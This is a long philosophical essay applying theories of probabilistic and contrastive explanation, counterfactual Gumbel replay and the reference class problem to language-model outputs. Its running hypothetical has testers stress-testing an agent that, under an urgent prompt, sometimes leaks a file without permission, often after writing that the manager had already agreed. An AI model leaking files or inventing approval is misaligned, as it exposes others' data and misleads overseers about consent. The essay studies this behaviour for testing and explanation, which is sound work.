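Van Fraassen grades an answer by how likely it is to be true, how much it favors the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. Hempel's demand that the outcome be expected and Salmon's demand for relevant factors both become ways of judging how much an answer favors the topic, and Salmon's rule about screening off becomes a way of comparing answers. Van Fraassen is less confident in this part of his theory than in his analysis of questions.

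An answer can favor the topic even if it lowers the topic's probability. In his example, the topic is one of ten outcomes that each have a probability of 0.099, and many other outcomes share the remaining 0.01. New information lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 and that of each of the other nine to less than 0.001, which leaves the topic far ahead of every alternative. Extra words in a prompt could likewise make a token slightly less probable but put it far ahead of the alternatives, by ruling out the tokens that were about as likely.

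This helps with the six runs in which the agent sent the file without the urgent line. Salmon's list explains them even though leaving out that line made sending less likely. Van Fraassen can say that "because the request wasn't urgent" is a bad answer, since the lack of urgency favors not sending.

An answer can also be just as good when another fact screens it off. If the testers ask which part of the prompt mattered, the urgent line is a good answer even if a sentence the agent wrote later is a much better predictor of sending. That sentence isn't part of the prompt, so it doesn't answer their question.

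### Why this rather than that

*The Explanation of Chance Events* (Percival, 1999) describes David Lewis's distinction between "plain" questions, such as why an atom decayed, and contrastive ones, such as why it decayed rather than surviving. Lewis thought that a plain question about a chance event could have an answer even if the contrastive one didn't.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this kind of compromise untenable. If chance outcomes have explanations, he argues, so do contrasts between them. Let $E$ be what happened, $A$ the alternative and $B$ our background assumptions. A factor $X$ is relevant to why $E$ happened rather than $A$ if

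$$P(E \mid X, B, E \text{ or } A) \neq P(E \mid B, E \text{ or } A)$$

Someone who asks this question already assumes that either $E$ or $A$ happened. Hitchcock therefore assumes the same and checks whether $X$ still changes the probability that it was $E$.

To apply this to the file-sending example, suppose that the agent sometimes asked the manager for permission instead of sending the file or declining:

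| Runs | Sent the file | Asked the manager | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the urgent line | 24 | 16 | 160 |
| Without the urgent line | 6 | 4 | 790 |

Among the runs in which the agent either sent the file or declined, it sent the file in 13% of the urgent ones and 3% overall. The urgent line is therefore relevant to why it sent the file rather than declining. Among the runs in which it either sent the file or asked the manager, it sent the file in 60% of the urgent ones and 60% overall, so the line is irrelevant to why it sent the file rather than asking. A company that wants its agent to ask first would need to look for another factor, such as the agent's claim that the manager had already agreed.

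Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, objects that relevance isn't enough for explanation. Hitchcock's condition applies equally to $E$ and $A$, since anything that changes the probability of one must change the probability of the other. The urgent line is therefore as relevant to the 160 urgent runs in which the agent declined, even though it made declining less likely.

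Sober requires that the factor cause both the outcome and the absence of the alternative, and that it make the outcome more probable than the alternative. With the urgent line, the agent had a 12% chance of sending the file and an 80% chance of declining, so the line can't explain why it sent the file rather than declining. This resembles Hempel's requirement, but the outcome only has to be more probable than a chosen alternative. If 20% of the balls in an urn are green and the rest are red, Sober thinks the urn's contents explain why someone drew a green ball rather than a purple one, but not why they drew a green ball rather than a red one.

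Sober is right that Hitchcock's condition doesn't identify what favored the outcome, but it can still rule out factors, as it did with urgency and asking the manager.

Sober also denies that when someone asks about two alternatives, we can always assume that one of them had to happen. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) gives an example of why we often can. A man hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more. His preference explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to the theater at all, which the person asking about the two plays takes for granted.

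### Runs, prompts and model versions

Gijsbers distinguishes contrasts between possible outcomes of one case from contrasts between two parallel cases. "Why did Smith, rather than Jones, get paresis?" concerns two people who could both have become ill. We answer it by applying the same generalization to each person, given that Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones didn't. Testers often want to compare parallel cases too, and what they can conclude depends on which cases they compare.

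Testers might ask why the agent sent the file in one urgent run but not in another with an identical prompt. Nothing in the prompt can explain the difference. Van Fraassen says that a question doesn't arise if we already know that every relevant answer is false, so testers should reject the question of which part of the prompt made the difference. They can still ask what differed in the text the agent sampled. In 18 of the 24 urgent runs in which it sent the file, the agent had first written that the manager agreed.

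If they ask why the agent sends the file more often for some prompts than for others, the urgent line is a good answer, and they can give it without knowing anything about the network.

Now suppose an earlier version of the agent sent the file in 2% of urgent runs, while the current version sends it in 12%. The urgent line can't explain this difference on its own, because both versions received it. The testers need to know what changed in the model, and perhaps what in its training caused the change. Finding a circuit in the current version isn't enough, because the earlier version might have the same circuit.

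*Position* (2026) criticizes interpretability research for neglecting such questions. Most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. But the mechanism behind a behavior can change as training continues. For example, induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier, help models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Models rely on these attention heads less as they memorize the task in their weights. A circuit that explains how an early version of a model does a task may therefore not explain how a later version does it.

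### The explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions and propose a list of virtues for comparing explanations that meet those conditions. They draw the list from the Bayesian, Kuhnian, Deutschian (after the physicist David Deutsch) and nomological traditions in philosophy. They count something as a virtue only if it makes an explanation more likely to be true, so the list doesn't change with the question, but they let researchers weigh the virtues differently for different goals.

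They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being "hard to vary" the most important. A fruitful explanation succeeds on data that the researchers didn't have when they proposed it. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score on

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures how complex the explanation is. The probability of the data given the explanation is what they call accuracy.

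They also grade four methods on how well each takes the virtues into account. Clustering, which sorts inputs into groups and represents each group by a typical member, does poorly at tracing causes. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler signals, get a middling grade for it. Circuit research does well on causes, but only moderately on simplicity and poorly on fruitfulness. Compact proofs do well on causes and directly reward accuracy and simplicity.

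Over the 1,000 runs, the logarithm of accuracy works like the logarithmic rule for scoring predictors, so it rewards correct probabilities, even low ones. Accounting for the urgent line raises the total by 26, so an explanation should mention it unless this adds more than 26 to the explanation's complexity. Mentioning the flag icon would add complexity without improving accuracy.

For a single run, the same formula can score a false explanation above the true one. If the agent sent the file, an explanation that wrongly gave urgent runs a 90% chance of sending would score higher than one that gave the true 12%, although it would score much lower over all 200 urgent runs. Accuracy is therefore a much better guide for judging explanations of a rate than explanations of a single output.

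Two other virtues on the list fit chance outcomes less well. An explanation scores higher on precision when its predictions are narrower, so a correct explanation of a 50% chance scores lower than a correct explanation of a 99% chance, which is close to elitism. Co-explanation is supposed to measure how well an explanation connects many observations, and its formula compares the joint probability of the data with the product of the observations' separate probabilities. If the runs are independent and the explanation states their exact rates, the two are equal and the score is zero. The urgent line then gets no credit for connecting the 24 urgent runs in which the agent sent the file.

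### A taxonomy of explanations

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies explanations instead of scoring them, using their level of organization, mode of analysis, the period of time they cover and how far they generalize. The paper uses this taxonomy to compare research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt, and on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data.

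In the file-sending example, the leak could be explained by a circuit that responds to urgency or by a change in training that made the agent leak more often. These explanations differ in level and in the period they cover. Both could be correct, because the first explains how the current model works and the second explains how it came to work that way. A result about this one prompt would also apply to fewer cases than a result about urgent requests in general.

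But someone could apply the taxonomy without deciding whether they are explaining a single output or its probability. Two researchers might study the same circuit with the same method in the same run and still disagree about whether the circuit explains why the agent sent the file or only why it had a 12% chance of sending it.

### Whether pluralism is too loose

Explanatory pluralism is the view that different aims call for different kinds of explanation. Williams and colleagues defend it for interpretability. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, find more or fewer features in the same network depending on the researchers' settings. Williams and colleagues suggest that the most useful way to divide a network into parts depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalization or detect deception. They question whether there is one correct set of parts, whereas many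 researchers see the variation in features as a failure to find the true ones.

Woodward thinks it is ad hoc to defend statistical explanation on pluralist grounds, by saying that even if it doesn't show what an outcome depends on, it is a legitimate explanation of another kind. If finding explanations is a goal of science, there must be real constraints on what counts as one, and they must give consistent results. Otherwise, he asks, why not say that there are two kinds of statistical explanation, one elitist and one egalitarian, each correct for its own examples? The two sides would then have nothing to disagree about, and calling a theory explanatory would be a poor reason to prefer it.

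A pluralist can still be strict once someone has stated the question. If the testers ask why the agent sent the file rather than asking the manager, the urgent line is the wrong answer by Hitchcock's condition, regardless of one's philosophy of explanation. If they ask what they could change to make leaks rarer, the flag icon is the wrong answer, because removing it doesn't change how often leaks happen. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) similarly groups methods by the interventions they are meant to support and judges each by how well those interventions work. It bases this on Woodward's account of explanation.

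The reply works only if something limits the questions. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen has no adequate way to restrict the relevance relation. Van Fraassen says that a witch's spell could count as a relevant kind of answer to why an electrical conductor warped, although we would then reject it as false. Requiring answers to be true isn't enough, since it is also true that the barometer fell before the storm, and that doesn't explain the storm. A pluralist must therefore also require that an answer really bear on the topic, and Woodward's test is a good candidate for this requirement when people want to know how to change a model's behavior.

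Even with that rule, Woodward could say that someone who asks whether an output was to be expected wants a prediction, not an explanation. That part of the dispute is mostly about the word "explanation", and testers can avoid it by saying exactly what they have explained. "Urgency explains the leaks" could mean several things, some of them false. "Urgency explains why the rate was 12% rather than 0.75%" is specific enough that another 1,000 runs could refute it.

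## Whether the random draw explains a sampled output

Two urgent runs with the same weights, prompt and settings differ only in the random draw, yet the agent sends the file in one and not in the other. If the draw is another input to the computer, it helps cause the output, and we can ask what the agent would have done with the same draw and a different prompt. If the draw stands for pure chance, nothing accounts for the output beyond its probability.

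### The seed

Strictly speaking, the draw is an input. A pseudo-random number generator starts from a number called the seed and computes all its later numbers from it. Beckers mentions several sources for the seed, such as the time of day or a fixed number in the program's code. With the same seed, weights, prompt and numerical conditions, the agent writes the same text.

Railton meant his 1978 account only for "genuinely indeterministic" processes, so it doesn't apply to ordinary sampling. In his mononucleosis example, the 1% of patients who don't get swollen glands might all have some unnoticed feature that prevents the swelling. The 99% figure would then measure how common that feature is, but no patient would ever have had a 99% chance of swelling. Seeds are like that feature, since about 12% of them lead the agent to send the file when the prompt is urgent, and whether a run has one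 of those seeds is fixed at the start. Railton accepted that his model would also exclude gambling devices if their workings are deterministic, writing that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance."

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, later found a role for statistics in explaining deterministic processes. The paper describes an ideal explanation that traces an event's entire causal history. Nobody could write out this ideal explanation, but we can explain an event by giving some information about it. For example, we give such information when we say that the First World War would have happened even if no bomb had exploded in Sarajevo. Classical statistical mechanics gives similar information about a gas by showing that it would have spread out from almost any starting arrangement of its molecules. By this standard, the 12% figure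 is informative about an urgent run in which the agent sent the file, because it means that the agent wouldn't have sent it with most other seeds.

If the testers replaced the generator with a device that gets its numbers from radioactive decay, then under Railton's strict rule, his 1978 model would now apply to every run. But the network would be the same and the agent would send the file just as often, so anyone who wants to understand the network has little reason to care about this difference.

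The seed has some features of an explanation. Suppose the logged seed was 4217 for one of the 24 urgent runs in which the agent sent the file. Together with the weights and the prompt, that seed implies the output, much as Hempel's laws and facts implied that the jar lid would loosen. It also passes Woodward's test, because with most other seeds the agent wouldn't have sent the file. And we can cite the seed, but not the prompt, to answer why the agent sent the file in this run but not in another with the same prompt.

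But we learn very little from the seed. Programmers design generators so that neighboring seeds give unrelated numbers, so 4217 has nothing else in common with the other seeds that lead to a leak. Banning it wouldn't make leaks noticeably rarer. The seed is mainly useful for reproducing the run.

The number the generator produced is more informative. For simplicity, we can treat the whole run as a single draw that decides whether the agent sends the file. The agent sends it if the number is below 0.12 with the urgent line, or below 0.0075 without the line. If the number was 0.05, the agent sent the file but wouldn't have without the line. If it was 0.003, the agent would have sent the file either way.

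Woodward would deny that the urgent line explains a single sending, because the agent might have sent the file without it. If we know that the random number was 0.05 and hold it fixed, we can rule that out, so the line does explain the sending by his standard. Radioactive atoms, as far as physicists know, have no such number to hold fixed.

### Replaying the noise

A real model samples many tokens in a row, each from tens of thousands of options. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describe ways to keep the randomness fixed in this case while changing something else. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.

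Both groups use the Gumbel-max trick. The software draws a separate random number, called noise, for every token in the vocabulary. It adds each token's noise to its logit and chooses the token with the largest sum. If $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $g_v$ is its noise, the chosen token is

$$\arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + g_v)$$

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value no greater than $x$ is $\exp(-\exp(-x))$. With this noise, each token is selected with exactly its softmax probability.

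In the refund example, suppose the noise for the four tokens is 0.2, 1.6, −0.3 and 0.9. We can then ask what the agent would have chosen with the same noise at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the logits.

| Next token | Logit | Noise | Sum | Sum at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 1.6 | 2.95 | 4.3 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
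| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

The agent escalated the case, but at the lower temperature it would have looked up the order. The same method works for a changed prompt or an edited network, where the software computes the new logits and adds the noise from the original draw.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token so they can reproduce the same noise. They point out that reusing the seed isn't enough if someone changes a word in the middle of an answer and has the model continue from there, because the generator would restart from its first number, which was originally used for the first token of the answer.

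Ravfogel and colleagues work from texts for which nobody recorded the sampling noise. At each position, the token that appears in the text must have had the largest sum of logit and noise. Their algorithm randomly picks a value for that sum, then picks smaller values for the other tokens' sums, all with the correct probabilities. The resulting noise could have produced the text, but it may differ from the noise that was actually used.

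Both methods have a property called counterfactual stability. If the prompt or network is changed and the same noise is replayed, the output can switch to another token only if the change made that token more probable relative to the original. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model samples token A when A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. If a change raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, replaying the noise always gives A again, while drawing a new sample would give B 30% of the time.

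### What replay has been used for

Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to look for side effects of editing a model. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, let the original model continue each one, and then replayed the same noise in the edited model. A perfectly targeted edit would leave almost all of these texts unchanged, because the same logits and noise give the same text. Comparing ordinary samples wouldn't work as well, since even an unedited model usually writes something different the second time.

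The replayed texts differed from the originals by 10–15%, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. Other ways of changing a model had larger side effects. For example, when the researchers compared Llama 3 with a version trained to follow instructions, a text about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about a squash player.

They also replayed 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. The edited model placed it in Rome in 54.6% of them and left it in Paris in the rest. It sometimes changed other details too. In one sentence, the Louvre's founding changed from Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre to Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

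The 54.6% figure may understate how well the edit worked. The researchers kept only sentences in which the original model had written "Paris", and the noise behind those sentences tends to favor that word. This bias would be small if the original model almost always wrote "Paris".

Chatzi and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3 for a short story about a captain, and it wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds the legendary Golden Isle but ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. The new story diverged after a few words when the random noise used in sampling was also new. When they reused the original noise, the story followed the first version almost word for word for a while, but then Maeve used a wish to bring back her lost love. Changing the name was enough to change the ending, at least with that noise.

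They also had Llama 3 invent people for a census, changed each person's sex, and reran the sampling with the same noise to see how the person's income changed. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The original men and women had the same median income, so comparing the two groups would not have shown this.

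Enough fresh samples could also reveal an average effect like this one, but replay needs fewer because it removes much of the random variation between the two versions of a person. But a claim about one invented person, such as the claim that she would have earned more as a man, depends on the sampling method.

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, use replay to turn a student's essay into a better one that still resembles the original. They infer noise that would have led a language model to write the essay, then replay that noise with instructions to aim for a higher score. Multiplying the noise by a larger number keeps the new essay closer to the old one. Teachers judged these essays more similar to the students' work than essays produced by other methods. The noise is useful for producing similar texts, but it had no part in causing the student's essay, so similarity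 alone doesn't show that a replay produces what would have happened.

### Beckers's reply

Beckers argues that we usually don't need to replay anything. To find out what a model might have written in response to a different prompt, we can run it on that prompt.

He distinguishes two ways of reading a language model. On the literal reading, the model includes the pseudo-random number generator and everything that sets its seed. On the idealized reading, each token is drawn at random with the probability the network gives it, and no hidden number determines the result. He says the Gumbel methods fit neither reading, because they treat the model as deterministic but also assume that researchers can replace its sampling method without turning it into a different model.

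Beckers prefers the idealized reading because it is closer to what people mean when they talk about a model. Suppose a model takes its seed from the clock, and we run it on a Tuesday. On the literal reading, its most likely response to another prompt could change completely if we also imagine running it on Wednesday. People who ask about the prompt don't mean to ask about the day. Computer scientists also normally ignore how the machine produces random numbers when they reason about programs that use them.

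His method follows from a simple rule. An observed outcome tells us how a random process turned out under the conditions it actually faced, but not how it would have turned out under other conditions. Every token that a language model writes depends on the whole prompt, so a different prompt means different conditions for every token. Nothing carries over from the original output. If prompt $x$ led to output $y$, the probability that prompt $x^*$ would have led to output $y^*$ is

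$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

The right-hand side is just the probability of $y^*$ given $x^*$. Anyone who can run the model can estimate it, even without access to its weights or random numbers.

Beckers also thinks that a bias toward similar outputs hinders counterfactual explanation, which explains an output by finding a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different one. Replay favors the original output, which makes such changes harder to find. Suppose that rewording the urgent line would cut the chance of sending the file from 12% to 6%. Under replay, the agent would still send the file in half of the runs where it originally did. With fresh sampling, it would send the file in only 6% of them.

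*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) makes the related criticism that replay can distort the meaning of an agent's actions, because it always makes the original token more likely than it would otherwise be under the new prompt. Suppose an agent answered "Yes" when asked whether to send a file. If the question had been whether to refuse, the same noise would still favor "Yes", which would now mean the opposite.

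Fresh samples have the reverse problem of sometimes making an irrelevant factor look important. Suppose the agent sent the file in an urgent run with the flag icon, which doesn't affect the chance of sending. A fresh sample has an 88% chance of not sending the file if the icon is removed, and a 99.25% chance if the urgent line is removed. By these figures alone, the icon seems to explain the sending almost as well as the line does. Replay gives the much more sensible answer that the agent would certainly still have sent the file without the icon.

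Philosophers have discussed a similar puzzle about coins, named after Sidney Morgenbesser. *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism* (Phillips, 2007) describes a version in which a man calls heads while a truly random coin is in the air, and it lands tails. It seems right to say that he would have won if he had called tails. We keep the result fixed because his call had no effect on it. *Morgenbesser's Coin* (Loewenstein) reports that most philosophers agree with this judgment, but gives reasons to doubt it.

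Beckers could reply that a prompt differs from a bet because the model processes the prompt before it generates each token. This reply is convincing for the urgent line, which changes the probabilities, but less so for the icon, which doesn't. He could also compare fresh samples with and without the icon to show that the icon is irrelevant. But that comparison explains the probability of sending the file, not why the agent sent it in that run.

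### 6.25% or 0.75%

Suppose we pick one of the 24 urgent runs in which the agent sent the file, and again treat it as a single draw with two possible results. How likely is it that the agent would have sent the file in that run without the urgent line?

Since the agent sent the file, the number drawn must have been below 0.12. Without the line, the agent would have needed a number below 0.0075. If all we know is that the number was below 0.12, the chance that it was also below 0.0075 is

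$$\frac{0.0075}{0.12} = 0.0625$$

Replay gives this answer, 6.25%, and Gumbel noise gives the same result. For the model to send, the noise for sending must exceed the noise for not sending by at least 1.99 with the line and at least 4.89 without it. Only 6.25% of the draws with a gap of at least 1.99 also reach 4.89. A fresh sample without the line has a 0.75% chance of sending, whatever happened in the original run.

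The two methods give the same figure for how often the agent would send the file if the testers removed the line from all 200 urgent runs, but they give different sets of runs in which it would do so.

| Urgent runs | Expected to send without the line, by replay | Expected to send without the line, by fresh sampling |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 in which the agent sent the file | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| The 176 in which it didn't | 0 | 1.32 |
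| All 200 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the 176 runs were replayed without the line, the agent would never send the file, because removing the line only makes sending less likely. Fresh sampling does not distinguish among the 200 runs.

On the assumptions behind replay, the 6.25% means there is a 93.75% chance that the line made the difference in this run, so the testers can attribute about 22 or 23 of the 24 sendings to the line. To decide whether removing the line would make the agent safe enough, they need the 0.75%, which is how often the agent will send the file if nobody includes the line.

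Both methods predict the same rates, so measuring how often the agent sends the file cannot show that either number is wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that two models of a system can predict the same results for every intervention but imply different things about what would have happened in a particular case.

Even with the randomness fixed, the answer can be anything from 0% to 6.25%, depending on how the software assigns the random numbers to outputs. Gumbel noise gives the maximum. Suppose instead that the software sends the file for numbers below 0.12 when the line is present and for numbers above 0.9925 when it is absent. The rates would still be 12% and 0.75%, but no number would lead to sending in both cases, so the answer would be 0%. Beckers uses a similar example to show that a model's probabilities don't determine its counterfactuals.

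The blog post *Counterfactuals thick and thin* gives a simpler version of this problem. If someone guesses the result of a coin toss, we normally keep the result fixed when we imagine a different guess. We could instead keep fixed whether the guess was right, in which case changing the guess would change the result. That is silly, but the probabilities alone don't rule it out, just as Salmon couldn't determine from probabilities alone what causes what.

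Beckers's framework also allows researchers to require stability without using Gumbel noise. They exclude any output whose probability rose by a smaller factor than the original output's, or fell by a larger one, and then sample from the rest. In our example, this excludes nothing for the 24 runs, so the answer stays at 0.75%. The higher figure of 6.25% therefore comes from how replay assigns the noise, not from stability. But Beckers's version rules out sending in the other 176 runs, so it predicts too few sendings without the line, only 0.18 across all 200 runs when the measured rate implies 1.5.

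If the testers saved the random numbers, they could remove the urgent line and rerun the agent with the same numbers. This would show, without relying on a probability, whether that software would have sent the file in each of the 24 runs. If the software assigns numbers in the usual way, the average over many such runs should be close to 6.25%. Beckers could accept this result but say that it describes the sampling software rather than the model. For someone investigating a particular leak, though, the software is part of the system that leaked the file.

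Replaying a real agent is harder than this example suggests. Once one token changes, the remaining noise applies to a different text. An added word can shift the later tokens, so that noise that helped choose a verb now helps choose a comma. A different email can also lead to different tool results. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) therefore models the agent's environment as well as its sampling to estimate what would have followed from a different request. The further the replay moves from the original run, the more its result depends on such modeling choices, and the less we can learn from it about why the agent sent the file.

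## Which cases a probability should be taken over

Most accounts of chance outcomes rely on an outcome's probability, but a single run belongs to several groups with different rates. Take an urgent run in which the agent wrote "the manager already agreed" and then sent the file. The agent sent the file in 3% of all 1,000 runs, in 12% of the urgent runs, and in 90% of the urgent runs with that sentence. Hempel's standard requires a high probability, so sending the file could have an explanation if we use the 90% figure, but not if we use the 12% or 3% figure.

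A probability's reference class is the set of cases it is taken over, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing that set the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a life insurer who wants to know how likely Alice is to die within a year. Nobody else is exactly like Alice, so the insurer has to group her with people who resemble her in some respects, such as age, weight or medical history. Different groupings give different death rates.

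### The narrowest class

Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we have adequate statistics. Someone who knows that a run was urgent shouldn't use the 3% figure, and someone who has also read the agent's sentence shouldn't use the 12% figure.

The word "adequate" matters because narrow classes contain fewer cases. The standard error is the typical amount by which a measured rate misses the true one. For the 24 sendings in 200 urgent runs, it is

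$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.023$$

or about 2.3 percentage points. For the narrowest class it is nearly three times as large:

| Class | File sent | Rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 30 of 1,000 | 3% | 0.5 points |
| Urgent runs | 24 of 200 | 12% | 2.3 points |
| Urgent runs with the sentence | 18 of 20 | 90% | 6.7 points |

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes worse problems. Suppose that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that Eric has jaundice. Eric also belongs to a narrower class, made up of himself and every jaundiced patient without hepatitis. Almost nobody in that class has hepatitis, so Reichenbach's rule implies that Eric almost certainly doesn't have it. We could support nearly any conclusion by inventing a class like this.

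The later philosophers Henry Kyburg and John Pollock tried to prevent this by restricting which classes count, in particular by excluding "either/or" classes. But some useful statistics take that form. A doctor might know only the combined rate of an inherited disease in two populations, and couldn't use it for a baby from either one under the restriction.

Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. In another of Bacchus and colleagues' examples, Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. We know that 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease and 9% of heavy smokers do, but we have no figures for people with both. Reichenbach thought we couldn't infer anything about such a case until we had collected more data.

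Bacchus and colleagues conclude that a probability should draw on everything we know, and that looking for one right class is a mistake. A puzzle that Roth and Tolbert use to illustrate the problem also supports this conclusion. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid for admission. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person who is both a Boy Scout and a Canadian. His chance of having paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether we class him with everyone at the rodeo, the Scouts or the Canadians. But if Alfred hadn't paid, the nine Scouts and two Canadians who did would be 11 different people, and only 10 people paid. Alfred must therefore have paid, although no single class shows this.

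### Hempel, Salmon and Hájek

Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity is a more careful version of Reichenbach's rule because it doesn't call for using a narrower class in which the outcome is just as probable, such as the urgent runs with the flag icon.

The problem is that the class depends on what we know, as in the mononucleosis example. If Jones's glands swell, Hempel would accept an explanation of the swelling before anyone reads Jones's medical history and reject it afterwards, even though the explanation contains no false statement. Railton objected that this leaves no room for asking whether the explanation is true.

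Similarly, by Hempel's standard, a tester who has read the log can explain the run with the sentence about the manager, but a tester who has seen only the prompt can't.

Salmon avoided this by requiring the class to be homogeneous in fact, so that no further factor, known or unknown, would change the probability. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can find or verify such a class with finite data, because the requirement covers every way of dividing the class. There are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ ways to divide the 200 urgent runs into two groups, and in nearly all of them the two groups have slightly different rates. One division separates the runs with a sending from the rest, so the requirement also has to exclude divisions that use the outcome itself.

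The problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability face versions of it too. If a probability measures how strongly a physical setup tends to produce a result, we have to say which features belong to the setup. If it measures how confident a person should be, we have to say what evidence that confidence should rest on. Hájek thinks some accounts avoid the problem, but only by leaving it unclear why probability should guide our beliefs and actions.

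Hájek suggests that every probability is relative to a condition. On this view, sending the file has a probability only given some condition, such as the urgent line, or the line and the sentence about the manager. The figures of 3%, 12% and 90% then don't conflict, because they have different conditions. He concedes that we still have to decide which figure to rely on.

### What a language model settles

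Language models fit this suggestion well because every probability they compute is conditional on a context. For an exact context and fixed settings, the network computes the probability of each possible next token, so nobody has to estimate it from similar cases. To estimate the probability of a kind of output, such as sending the file, testers can run the same prompt as often as they like, whereas the life insurer can observe Alice's life only once.

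The testers also know more about their class than Salmon's critics would expect. If we treat the random draw as pure chance, runs with the same prompt, weights, settings and numerical conditions form a homogeneous class when they start, and the testers know this from how the software works. If we count the seed as a factor, it divides the class into runs certain to end in a sending and runs certain not to.

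The network doesn't settle which context to use, because the context grows with every token. Let $Y$ be 1 if the agent sends the file and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\mathcal{F}_t$ be the prompt and all the text written up to step $t$. The probability of sending at that step is

$$\Phi_t = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathcal{F}_t]$$

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) uses this definition for the probability that a reasoning model's final answer will be correct. At the end of the text, $\Phi_t$ equals $Y$, so it is either 0 or 1.

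In an urgent run, the probability starts at 12%. It rises to 90% if the agent writes the sentence about the manager, which happens 10% of the time, and falls to 3.3% if it doesn't. These figures average out to the original one, since 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.033 ≈ 0.12. So the 12% is correct given the context at the start of the run, and the 90% is correct given the context that includes the sentence.

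Real models show the same movement. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents chose among four actions. Before an agent had written any reasoning, the action it eventually took had an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected if all four were equally likely. That probability rose as the agent wrote. The chance that its preferred action would change by the next measurement fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last.

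The change can be sudden. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that in most reasoning texts, a single sentence took the model from having no settled guess to its final answer. Gemma 4 26B often reached that point after 13–23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%.

Under Reichenbach's rule, we would condition on as much of the text as possible. But once the agent has written the complete command to send the file, the probability of sending is 1, and "it sent the file because it had written the command to send the file" is hardly an explanation. The rule would also make Hempel's requirement of high probability useless, because any output, however strange, becomes practically certain if we condition on the text up to a late enough point.

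The narrowest class is therefore the best for predicting what a run will do next, but not necessarily for explaining it. A company that wants to know how risky urgent requests are needs the 12% figure, while someone who wants to know where a particular run went wrong needs to see how the probability changed during it. In our run, the jump from 12% to 90% is the most informative fact, even though the probability rose further a few words later.

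The 90% figure is an average over 20 runs that share one sentence but differ in the rest of their text, so the chance of sending might have been 99% in one run and 60% in another. Testers can estimate the chance for a single run by resampling, or running the agent many times from the end of that sentence in that run's log. About 170 continuations would bring the standard error down to 2.3 points.

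Doing this at every token would take a lot of compute. *Forking Fast* (2026) reduces the compute needed by pooling samples from neighboring positions and starting a new group wherever the probabilities change sharply. This is about four times as efficient and just as accurate at finding those changes. It applies Salmon's idea in practice, since positions go in the same class as long as the words between them make little difference to the probabilities.

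Testers also have to specify what happens after the chosen point. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* distinguishes letting a model continue from making it stop and answer at once. An agent might have a 90% chance of sending the file if it continues, but only a 50% chance if it has to decide immediately.

### Which prompts and which outputs

The reference class problem applies fully to behavior rates, because they depend on the mix of prompts. If only 2% of a company's real requests were urgent, the company should expect a rate of about 1% rather than the 3% the testers found. Nothing in the network makes either mix the right one, but a forecast for that company should use the company's own mix.

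The choice of prompts affects claims about mechanisms too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in three language models on three simple tasks. They repeated each search 100 times, each time using a new set of prompts drawn at random from the original set, with some prompts repeated and others left out. On average, only 56% of the connections found in either of two circuits were in both.

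Circuit searches usually score each connection by its average effect on the output over many prompts, so a connection's importance is also an average over a reference class. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated some of these effects exactly and found that a connection's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size.

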